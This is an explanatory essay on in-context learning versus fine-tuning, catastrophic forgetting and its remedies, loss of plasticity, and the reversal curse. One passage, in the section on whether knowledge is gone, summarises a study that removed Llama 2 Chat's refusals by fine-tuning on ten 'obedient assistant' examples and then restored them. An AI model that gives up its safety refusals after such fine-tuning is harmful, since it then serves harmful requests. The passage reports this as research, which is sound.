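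This result is strong evidence against the idea that a network can only retrieve stored answers. The letters acquire their meanings within the prompt, and the network reasons correctly about a group absent from its training. But it had trained on many other groups, and the unseen ones obey the same laws. The network has what groups have in common stored in its weights and works out the particular group from the prompt, much as the regression networks had linear functions in their weights and inferred the coefficients from the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that a model with no training on groups could learn those laws from a prompt.

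### A language from one book

Full-sized models are trained on so much text that unfamiliar material is hard to find. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. Their materials included a 500-page grammar, a word list and a set of translated sentences. With these in the prompt, models could translate between Kalamang and English, though less well than a person who had studied the same materials.

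A grammar book contains both explanations and examples, and *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two. This grammar has over a thousand sentences with their translations. When the researchers added the explanations to the translated sentences, the score for translation into Kalamang rose by 0.7 points, and the score for translation into English fell by 0.3. Neither change was statistically significant. When they removed the translated sentences, scores dropped by up to 8 points. (The score, chrF++, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a reference.)

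So the models learned things from the prompt that their training had not supplied, mostly words and patterns they could match to the sentence they were given. They made little use of grammatical explanations, such as how the language marks possession. A linguist would find these explanations valuable, and Byrnes's doubts about learning from textbooks concern this kind of text. But the explanations may have added little because the examples already showed most of what they described. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Kalamang, though unfamiliar, has familiar features such as nouns, verbs and word order.

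*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that how well a model uses explanations depends on its size. Models were given written rules and strategies before playing games such as checkers, poker and Stratego. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, won less often with this advice than without it, while models with 14 and 32 billion weights usually won more often. But these games are well known, so the advice may have prompted the larger models to use what they had already learned in training.

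### Learning from supplied documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, is a broader test of unfamiliar material. Experts wrote 500 documents or collections of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some experts invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. Others altered real facts, or used specialist and recent sources that were unlikely to be in training data. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. When the researchers withheld the documents, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

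With the documents, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%. GPT-5.2, a newer version, solved only 18.1%, and letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by just 2.5 points.

These percentages make the models look worse than they were. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets them all. If the requirements were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained formatting errors, which have little to do with learning. Two other kinds of error are more relevant: the model ignored something in the documents in 55% of its failed answers and misused something in 62%, with some answers failing for several reasons.

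In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and a request for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a function that doesn't exist. It correctly refused to use the function, but its proposed alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, as well as the drone's number and the destination. It had clearly learned part of the manual but failed to apply all of it at once.

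The results vary a lot with the kind of learning required, and models in these tests were better at following a written rule than at discovering one. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying written regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. The average across models was about 12% in the category that required finding a law in experimental data or working within a simulated environment.

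*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried to trace about 17,500 of the requirements to the prompts and located 95.5% of them, usually as explicit statements. It also tested twelve methods for helping models use their context, and found limited gains over giving them the full text. *CLBench-V* (2026) is a separate benchmark that adds charts, maps and images. It distinguishes between finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, and identifies the last as the hardest.

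CL-bench is good evidence that models from late 2025 learned unreliably from documents, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit, and several generations of models have followed. It also doesn't test the hardest case, in which the underlying concepts are new too. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in these tasks is new, but that the model uses reasoning abilities it already has. A fictional legal system still has courts, precedents and contracts, and in the expenses example, a model learning the unfamiliar policy would already know what a receipt is.

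### A model from 1930

Researchers can train a model on text that predates the material they want to test it on, instead of looking for material that a modern model hasn't seen. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie* with a model of 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern text from the web.

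They then tested several such pairs of models, of different sizes, on a standard set of exercises in Python, a programming language from 1991. The prompt contained a few Python functions as examples. Each model got a hundred attempts at each exercise, and one correct attempt counted as success. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included plenty of code, but they solved some exercises, and the number solved rose slowly with model size.

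Their successes were all very short programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but ciphers and subtraction were familiar long before 1930, so the model could have got the idea from its training and needed only the notation from the prompt. The model also had a hundred attempts at each exercise, so a one-character change could be partly luck.

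The model has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some text from after the cut-off also got past the filter. If any code got through too, even these modest successes would be weaker evidence of learning from the prompt.

The failures don't do much to show that frozen weights are a barrier, since a weak learner might fail at Python anyway. The model is small by current standards, and much of its training text came from poor scans. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The prompts also contained only example programs, whereas a person would want a textbook and a chance to try things out. Repeating the test on the larger, GPT-3-level model that Levine and colleagues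 planned would be more informative.

### Inferring rules in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, tests whether a system can infer a rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to move each shape towards the wall of its own colour, unless the shape has a hole. The puzzles draw on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each is supposed to combine them in a new way.

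OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Sceptics can no longer cite o3's score as evidence that language models can't infer new rules from a prompt.

Both models saw the same examples in each puzzle, so the newer model's improvement came from how its developers had built and trained it, and perhaps from how long it could reason. It matters how specific that training was. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the organisers keep the test puzzles private. Practice on similar puzzles is much more plausible. About a thousand training puzzles are public, a program can generate endless variations on them, and a checker can mark each answer automatically, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning.

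ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmark, noticed in late 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's mapping between numbers and colours in its reasoning. The prompt had contained only grids of numbers and had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model's training data evidently included ARC material. Outsiders can't work out how much this raised its score, because companies don't publish enough about their training data.

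Practice probably explains a good part of the rise, since it would teach a model which operations to expect and how to check a guess against the examples. It can hardly explain all of it, because the model still needs some real ability to infer rules to find the right combination for a puzzle it hasn't seen. Similarly, in In-Context Algebra, the model learned the laws in training but had to work out the particular group from the prompt. The puzzle result is better than that of Yadlowsky's small transformers, which couldn't add together two kinds of function they had already learned.

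A fairer test of the effect of practice would use puzzles built from operations that appear in none of the public sets, with the same model and the same time to reason. If the model's score stayed near 92%, similarity to the training puzzles would explain little of it. ARC-AGI-3 changes the format, but it also requires exploration, so a low score there could have other causes. Scores from entries that use test-time training can't settle the question either, because those entries update their weights on each puzzle's examples rather than learning only from the prompt.

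### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would need a subject whose concepts build on each other and which the model can't reduce to something it already knows. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment gets such a subject by removing linear algebra from the training data, but this might leave the model too weak to learn much. Researchers could avoid that risk by inventing a subject whose definitions build on earlier ones, perhaps ten levels deep.

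They would give a strong model the textbook in its prompt, with unlimited room for notes, and test it on problems whose answers aren't in the book. They would then train a second copy of the model on the same subject, using as many worked problems as it needed, and give it the same test. Without this second copy, a failure in context might only mean that the subject was too hard for the model. If the copy with the textbook matched the trained copy at every level, the selection view would be very hard to defend. If it matched the trained copy for three levels and then fell to chance while the trained copy kept solving problems, that would strongly support Byrnes. A steady but slower decline would favour the milder view that models learn new concepts from context, but badly.

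The hard part would be showing that the subject is new. Mathematicians often discover that two theories are the same except for notation, and a capable model might likewise recognize the subject as a theory it already knows and use that knowledge. The researchers could check for this by testing the model with only the definitions before it reads the textbook, and by looking for shortcuts in its notes.

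No published study seems to combine all of this. CL-bench includes invented mathematical systems, but does not compare the model with a copy trained on them. Todd and colleagues controlled exactly what their network had seen, but trained it on the same family of problems they tested. The models trained on old text come closest to truly lacking the concepts, but so far they are too weak for their failures to mean much.

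## Why fine-tuning erases earlier knowledge and how far that can be prevented

Developers can train a model on material that it fails to learn from a prompt, but they then risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. This would be a strong reason to leave the weights alone and rely on context if it were unavoidable, but the lasting updates that critics want look much more practical if careful training can prevent it.

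### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

prediction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Task A has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, and the weights (1, 1) fit it. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 3. With the same weights, the model outputs 1, which is 2 too low.

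Suppose the developer now trains only on B. Each gradient update changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. With a step size of ½, *w*₁ goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5, then to 2.75, approaching 3. But *w*₂ stays at 1, because its input is 0. The final weights (3, 1) give the right answer for B but now give 4 for A.

The weights (3, −1) fit both tasks, so the tasks don't conflict and the model isn't too small for them. Training didn't find these weights because B's example doesn't constrain *w*₂, and A's example was no longer in the training data to correct the answer to 2.

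Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989. They taught a small network sums that involve the number 1, then sums that involve the number 2, and the network soon forgot the first set. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) contrasts this quick and drastic loss with the human brain, which naturally learns one thing after another. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, researchers mostly avoided the problem by training networks on evenly mixed data instead of a sequence of tasks. Fine-tuning lacks that protection because it trains the network on new data after the old data is gone.

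### Replay, penalties and LoRA

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, the first update on A and B together raises *w*₁ to 2, which raises the answer to A to 3. A's example now produces an error too, so the second update lowers *w*₂ to 0.5. The updates continue until the weights reach (3, −1), the only pair that fits both examples.

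Replay needs the old data, or something close to it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, works without it. After task A, it estimates how important each weight is to A, and it then penalises changes to the important ones:

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σₖ *F*ₖ(*w*ₖ − *w*ₖ\*)²

Here *w*ₖ\* is the value of weight *k* after task A, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *F*ₖ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output on A is to that weight. In the example, both weights have an input of 1 in task A, so *F* is 1 for both. The penalty keeps *w*₂ at 1, and *w*₁ settles at (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

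| How the model trains on B | Final weights | Answer to A (target 2) | Answer to B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| With replay of A | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| With EWC, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| With EWC, λ = 3 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Whatever the value of λ, the two errors add up to 2, so a stronger penalty only moves error from A to B. EWC fails here because it treats each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so *w*₁ could rise freely if *w*₂ fell by the same amount. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller version of the penalty that accounts for such combinations. In the example, it penalises only changes in the sum, so training can reach (3, −1). But it requires a number for every pair of weights, or about 50 billion billion numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

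The version that needs less computation works better when the network has spare weights. Suppose the model has a third weight, currently 0, whose input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. This weight doesn't affect task A, so the penalty doesn't restrict it, and training can reach (1, 1, 2), which fits both tasks.

LoRA keeps each weight matrix *W* frozen, trains two thin matrices *P* and *Q*, and uses *W* + *PQ* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a *P* with eight columns and a *Q* with eight rows hold 65,536 in total. The developer can remove *PQ* and get the original model back exactly, but while *PQ* is in use, it can change the model's answers on any task, including old ones.

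The two-weight model shows why a small addition can still do harm. If training may change the weights only along the direction (1, −1), learning B leads to (3, −1) and the answer to A is preserved. If the only allowed direction is (1, 1), learning B leads to (3, 3) and the answer to A becomes 6, which is worse than with ordinary training. B's example gives no reason to prefer the first direction.

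Some methods choose the direction of each update deliberately. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family that removes the part of each update that would interfere with earlier tasks. In the example, this turns the update (1, 0) into (½, −½), which leads to (3, −1) without replay. But these methods eventually run out of directions that don't interfere. Tasks A and B together determine both weights, so no method can add a third task, such as the input (0, 1) with target 5, without making the model wrong on A or B.

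### How much language models forget

In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues made one of the early measurements of this forgetting by fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as training went on, and between 1 and 7 billion weights, larger models declined more. On TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks trained in sequence, models also got worse at following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

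Later work suggests that larger models forget less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models lost less of their safety and helpfulness after fine-tuning on school mathematics with many settings, from mild to aggressive. The findings may disagree partly because the models differed in how much spare capacity they had. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, and argue that one trained on a great deal of text for its size has little room left. They took two small models, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and taught both Spanish while penalising changes to their existing behaviour. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second, like the two-weight model given a third task, could only improve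 in one language by getting worse in the other.

Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run. These models are probably among the hardest to update without erasing earlier knowledge. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also links long pretraining to more forgetting later, but attributes part of the effect to how training changes the weights rather than to a lack of spare capacity.

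The evidence on LoRA is mixed too. Dan Biderman and colleagues named their 2024 paper after its finding, "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same very small learning rate (the step size of the updates) for every method, and LoRA usually needs a larger one, so their result may be due more to that setting than to LoRA. It still supports the point from the two-weight model that changing fewer numbers doesn't guarantee less damage.

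Replay, which mixes old training text into the new, has the most consistent record of reducing forgetting. Hou and colleagues report that when Adam Ibrahim's team continued pretraining models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text, including a small share of the old text kept the loss of earlier knowledge close to negligible.

Unlike most networks, language models can also write their own replay data. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add, reverse digits, sort digits and do a second kind of addition, one after the other. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each task collapsed once it moved on to the next. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed them into the new training data.

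They then tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract or the start of a Python program. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on those passages. It learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. The penalty worked equally well with text from another developer's training data. But when they trained the model to predict that text instead, it forgot more than with no replay at all, presumably because the text was also new material to learn.

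Developers already use the method. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of new data, some of the model's original training data, and text generated by the unmodified model. But a random sample of self-generated text mostly covers what the model does often, so a rare ability could disappear, and three multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal the loss.

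### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method may also affect how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce answers from another source, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers the model writes itself. Researchers call RL on-policy because the training text comes from the current version of the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL and SFT on Qwen 2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion weights. They trained it separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of combinations of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill and left the old scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar levels on the new task only with substantial losses elsewhere, and the losses were worst in mathematics.

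Their explanation is that RL changes the model's outputs less. They measure the change with the KL divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ *p*(answer) · log(*p*(answer) / *q*(answer))

where *p* is the original model's probability for an answer and *q* is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the prompt asks for 2 + 2, and the original model sometimes gets it wrong.

| | "4" | "four" | "5" | KL from the original |
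|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| After RL | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.30 |
| After SFT on answers written "4" | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.58 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 98% of the time. RL rewards "4" and "four" alike, and the model tries them equally often, so their proportions stay the same. SFT also teaches the model the author's preference for digits, which is unrelated to arithmetic but accounts for most of the change. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, RL ends up at the solution closest to the original model. They call this tendency RL's Razor.

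*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that a habit such as writing "4" can damage other answers, using a simple model that scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose "yes" is always phrased the same way in the training data, but the wording of "no" varies. SFT then raises the score of that one "yes" on prompts like those in the new task. On an old prompt where "no" used to win narrowly, that "yes" can now score higher, even though every training example was correct. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so it doesn't come to favour one. The proof assumes that RL starts without favouring any wording and has a perfectly accurate reward, which real training only approximates.

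Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, for which they could test many variants, and 71% in the language models. When they gave SFT the correct answers that required the smallest change in outputs, it forgot less than RL. Training only on the model's own correct answers protected old skills about as well as full RL, while giving SFT wrong answers to avoid didn't help much. The protection therefore seems to come from using the model's own outputs.

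The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, explaining between 34% and 58% of the variation in the classifier. The two-weight model shows why this can happen. The point (3, −1) is farther from (1, 1) than (3, 1) is, but the model forgets task A only at (3, 1).

But the same example is a problem for RL's Razor. Both pairs of weights produce 3 on task B, the new task, so we can't use their outputs there to determine which model has forgotten A. Luo and colleagues object to the KL law on similar grounds. They prove that the loss on an old task can't exceed a limit set by how much the outputs change on that task's prompts. Changes on the new task's prompts can be used instead only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough.

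The attempts to replicate the law support this objection. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison used only six trained models. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two methods changed the model's outputs by almost exactly the same amount on a different measure, yet one preserved 83% of earlier performance and the other 95%.

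Several studies agree that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, which can be true even if the law is unreliable. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of reasoning models lost a negligible amount of instruction-following ability after RL. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned a sequence of tasks through RL with little forgetting, but forgetting returned when the researchers switched to SFT.

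Models trained with RL can also forget, however. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because they used tasks that had probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. They collected five recent tasks that combine images and text, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained a model with 4 billion weights on them in sequence. GRPO and GSPO in the table are common forms of RL.

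| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL lost 11 to 14 points, while SFT lost 22. Penalizing output changes on the current task, which should help according to the KL law, slowed learning and didn't reliably improve the final result across model sizes.

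Their own method is a relative of EWC that uses RL. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, which are assumed to matter most to that task, and discourages later training from changing them. It lost only about 2 points. When the researchers marked the same number of weights at random, the final accuracy was no better than with ordinary GSPO, so the choice of weights matters. On eleven other benchmarks, the model's average rose from 59.5% before training to 64.3%, whereas SFT lowered it to 44.9%. Protecting individual weights fails in the two-weight model, but a network with 4 billion weights apparently has enough of them for it to work, at least over five tasks.

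### How much depends on the settings

Much of the gap in forgetting between SFT and on-policy training may come from researchers' choice of settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeats experiments from two other studies that credit on-policy training with preventing forgetting. One experiment fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. Lowering the learning rate and averaging each update over fewer examples reduced the model's score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on the old ones. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the reduction was about one question.

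A researcher who looks only at the new task would choose the harsher setting and conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes catastrophic forgetting. With gentler settings, the model also learned chemistry and then tool use without losing the chemistry. A larger model with 14 billion weights behaved similarly.

Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method that also learns from written examples. The two were about equal on chemistry and tool use once both had suitable settings. On questions from the American bar exam, with losses on old abilities limited to 3 points, SFT improved the score by 7.3 points and self-distillation by 18.5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems to have an advantage when a task is hard to learn without losing old abilities, although the advantage is smaller than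 earlier comparisons suggested.

But careless tuning can't easily explain the whole gap reported in RL's Razor, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried dozens of settings and compared each method's best results. Joshi and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, and the two results remain hard to reconcile.

The two-weight model also doesn't explain why a low learning rate helps, since *w*₁ ends at 3 with any step size that lets training converge. In a large network, many different sets of weights fit the new data, and the step size affects which one training reaches. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the damage from a single update, which grows with the learning rate and with the square root of the current error. On this account, the early updates are the riskiest, because the model is still bad at the new task, so developers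 should start with a low learning rate and raise it later. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that distinguished the harmful runs, so for now developers have to test the old abilities to know whether they have survived.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that fails a test it used to pass may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but no longer use it. The two-weight model has lost it, because you can't work out from the weights (3, 1) that A's target was 2. Large models often retain the knowledge but stop using it.

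*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) starts from an attack on the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat. The model originally refused every harmful request in a standard test, but after ten rounds of training on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant, it refused none. The researchers thought it implausible that so little data could erase the effect of perhaps 100,000 safety examples. To test this, they briefly trained the damaged model on ten harmful requests paired with the refusals the original model would have given.

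Brief retraining of this kind can restore a lost ability. Zheng and colleagues call such a loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to the model no longer connecting a prompt with the right task. They found that freezing the lowest layers prevents much of it.

Suhas Kotha and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the prompt, without retraining, can recover abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning. For example, translating a request into a language that the fine-tuning data didn't use can bring back an ability that seems lost in English. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to treat any prompt as an instance of the new task, and an unusual prompt makes this less likely.

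Results from Joshi and colleagues suggest the same. Most of the losses they measured were on tests that require the model to write something, such as code, solutions to mathematical problems or refusals. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed comparatively stable. The model may therefore have kept its knowledge but become worse at producing suitable answers. However, the two groups of tests cover different subjects, so a better comparison would test the same knowledge in both formats.

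Recovery through a prompt is clearer evidence that knowledge survived fine-tuning than recovery through retraining, because a prompt changes no weights and so can't have put the knowledge back. Retraining could teach an ability again instead of uncovering it. To check for this, a good control would give the same ten refusals to a model that never had safety training and see whether it learns to refuse as widely.

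Fine-tuning can also disrupt the parts of a model that support its existing abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined which attention heads contribute to these abilities in a 3-billion-weight model, and how well those heads still worked after training on science questions. The model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning disrupted these heads more. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at one moment can't show whether a network's knowledge is gone or only hidden. Most of these studies measure forgetting by the drop in benchmark scores, which therefore gives only an upper limit on how much knowledge a model has lost.

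### Loss of plasticity

A network that trains for a very long time can also gradually become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Either this or forgetting old tasks can happen without the other.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024. In one of their tests, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 60,000 images. The researchers then rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way, which made a new task of equal difficulty. They repeated this many times without resetting the network's weights. With ordinary training, the network eventually learned each new arrangement less well than the early ones.

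One cause is that units in the network go dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its weights drift so far that its input is always negative, its output and gradient are always zero, so training can no longer revive it. Weights can also grow so large that ordinary updates hardly change what the network does.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets one of the network's least useful units every so often during training. It estimates a unit's usefulness from how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. A reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't change the network's output. The algorithm then protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn over long sequences of tasks.

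### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton based his claim on the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The digit experiment doesn't test that claim, because it scores the network only on the current arrangement of pixels and never returns to an old one. Resetting units could make forgetting worse, because an ability the network hasn't used for a month may depend on units that have been inactive for that long, and the algorithm treats inactive units as useless.

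Giving each weight its own step size, which Sutton and Javed also propose, can't help in the original two-weight example. Task B produces no gradient for *w*₂, so *w*₂ stays at 1 whatever its step size, and a smaller step size for *w*₁ only slows learning on task B.

With the spare third weight, the proposal works. If the step size of *w*₁ is a hundredth of the third weight's, training on B alone moves *w*₁ only to about 1.02, and the answer to A becomes 2.02, whereas equal step sizes would make it 3. The two ideas work well together because resetting units supplies spare weights and the step sizes protect the others. But the network has to learn suitable step sizes before the damage occurs and keep finding weights that nothing important depends on. The capacity limit that Marek and colleagues measured would eventually apply here too.

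The closest test at the scale of language models is probably that of Luo and colleagues, whose method also protects individual weights and stores no old data. It lost only 2 points, which is encouraging for Sutton. Replay with self-generated text and gentler learning rates are also encouraging. None of these methods requires developers to start over with a new kind of network, which Javed thinks is necessary.

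All these results come from easier conditions than the ones Sutton has in mind. The models learned at most a handful of tasks, each with many examples, and someone decided when one task ended and the next began. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem it was solving. He thought Google's Nested Learning, a design whose layers update at different speeds, probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

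That may be enough for a developer who updates a model occasionally. A company that retrains its expenses assistant every few months can mix in old data, use a low learning rate and check the old abilities before it releases the new version. An assistant that updates its weights after every correction has no pause between updates for these steps, and the longest sequence in these language-model experiments is far shorter than a year of corrections.

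## How well a model can use what fine-tuning taught it

Even when fine-tuning does no damage, a model may learn to repeat a new fact but fail a question that depends on it, though it would answer easily if the fact were in its prompt. A company that trains its expenses assistant on the 40-euro rule also expects the assistant to know what to do about a 55-euro taxi fare, and to name taxis when someone asks which expenses have a 40-euro limit.

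### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". The training data stated each fact in 30 wordings. For some people the name always came first, and for others the description did. The researchers then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

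| Order in the training data | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Given a description, the largest model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. The researchers tried other models and settings, added facts in both orders so the model could learn the pattern, and in one run used 100 wordings of each fact, but none of this helped. When the prompt included the statement and three worked examples of the task, however, GPT-3 models of every size got 97 to 100% of the reversals right.

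Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on "A is B" reduces only the error in predicting B after A. The gradient update therefore changes what the network computes when it processes A, but may not change what it computes when it processes B. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can presumably match the description in the question to the earlier copy of it and retrieve the name beside it.

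The same effect seems to occur outside controlled experiments. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is more tentative, because outsiders don't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals. People also find it harder to recite things backwards, though the researchers knew of no human case as stark as the one they found in models.

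The reversal curse depends on how the model is trained, so it isn't a general limit on what weights can hold. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, and the models became far better at reversed questions. They also explain why training on more internet text doesn't solve the problem. Most facts are rare, so even trillions of tokens may state a given fact in only one order.

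### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on several kinds in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it the same multiple-choice questions.

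The experiments used mostly nonsense words to keep the model from relying on earlier knowledge. One set of documents contained comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to infer the reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another set contained pairs of premises, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The largest set had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, which copied the structure of real categories under invented names.

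The model answered questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiment almost perfectly when the documents were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it always chose names that had come at the end of its training sentences. In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on the syllogisms and, by a smaller margin, on the nonsense comparisons.

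Learning from context did not always have a clear advantage over fine-tuning. After training on the articles, the fine-tuned model could reverse some facts, perhaps because related facts also helped it find the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has two reasons to connect eagles with birds. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, both methods did poorly and context helped very little. A smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy in context fell considerably. Learning from context therefore seems to need a fairly strong model and text it can read easily.

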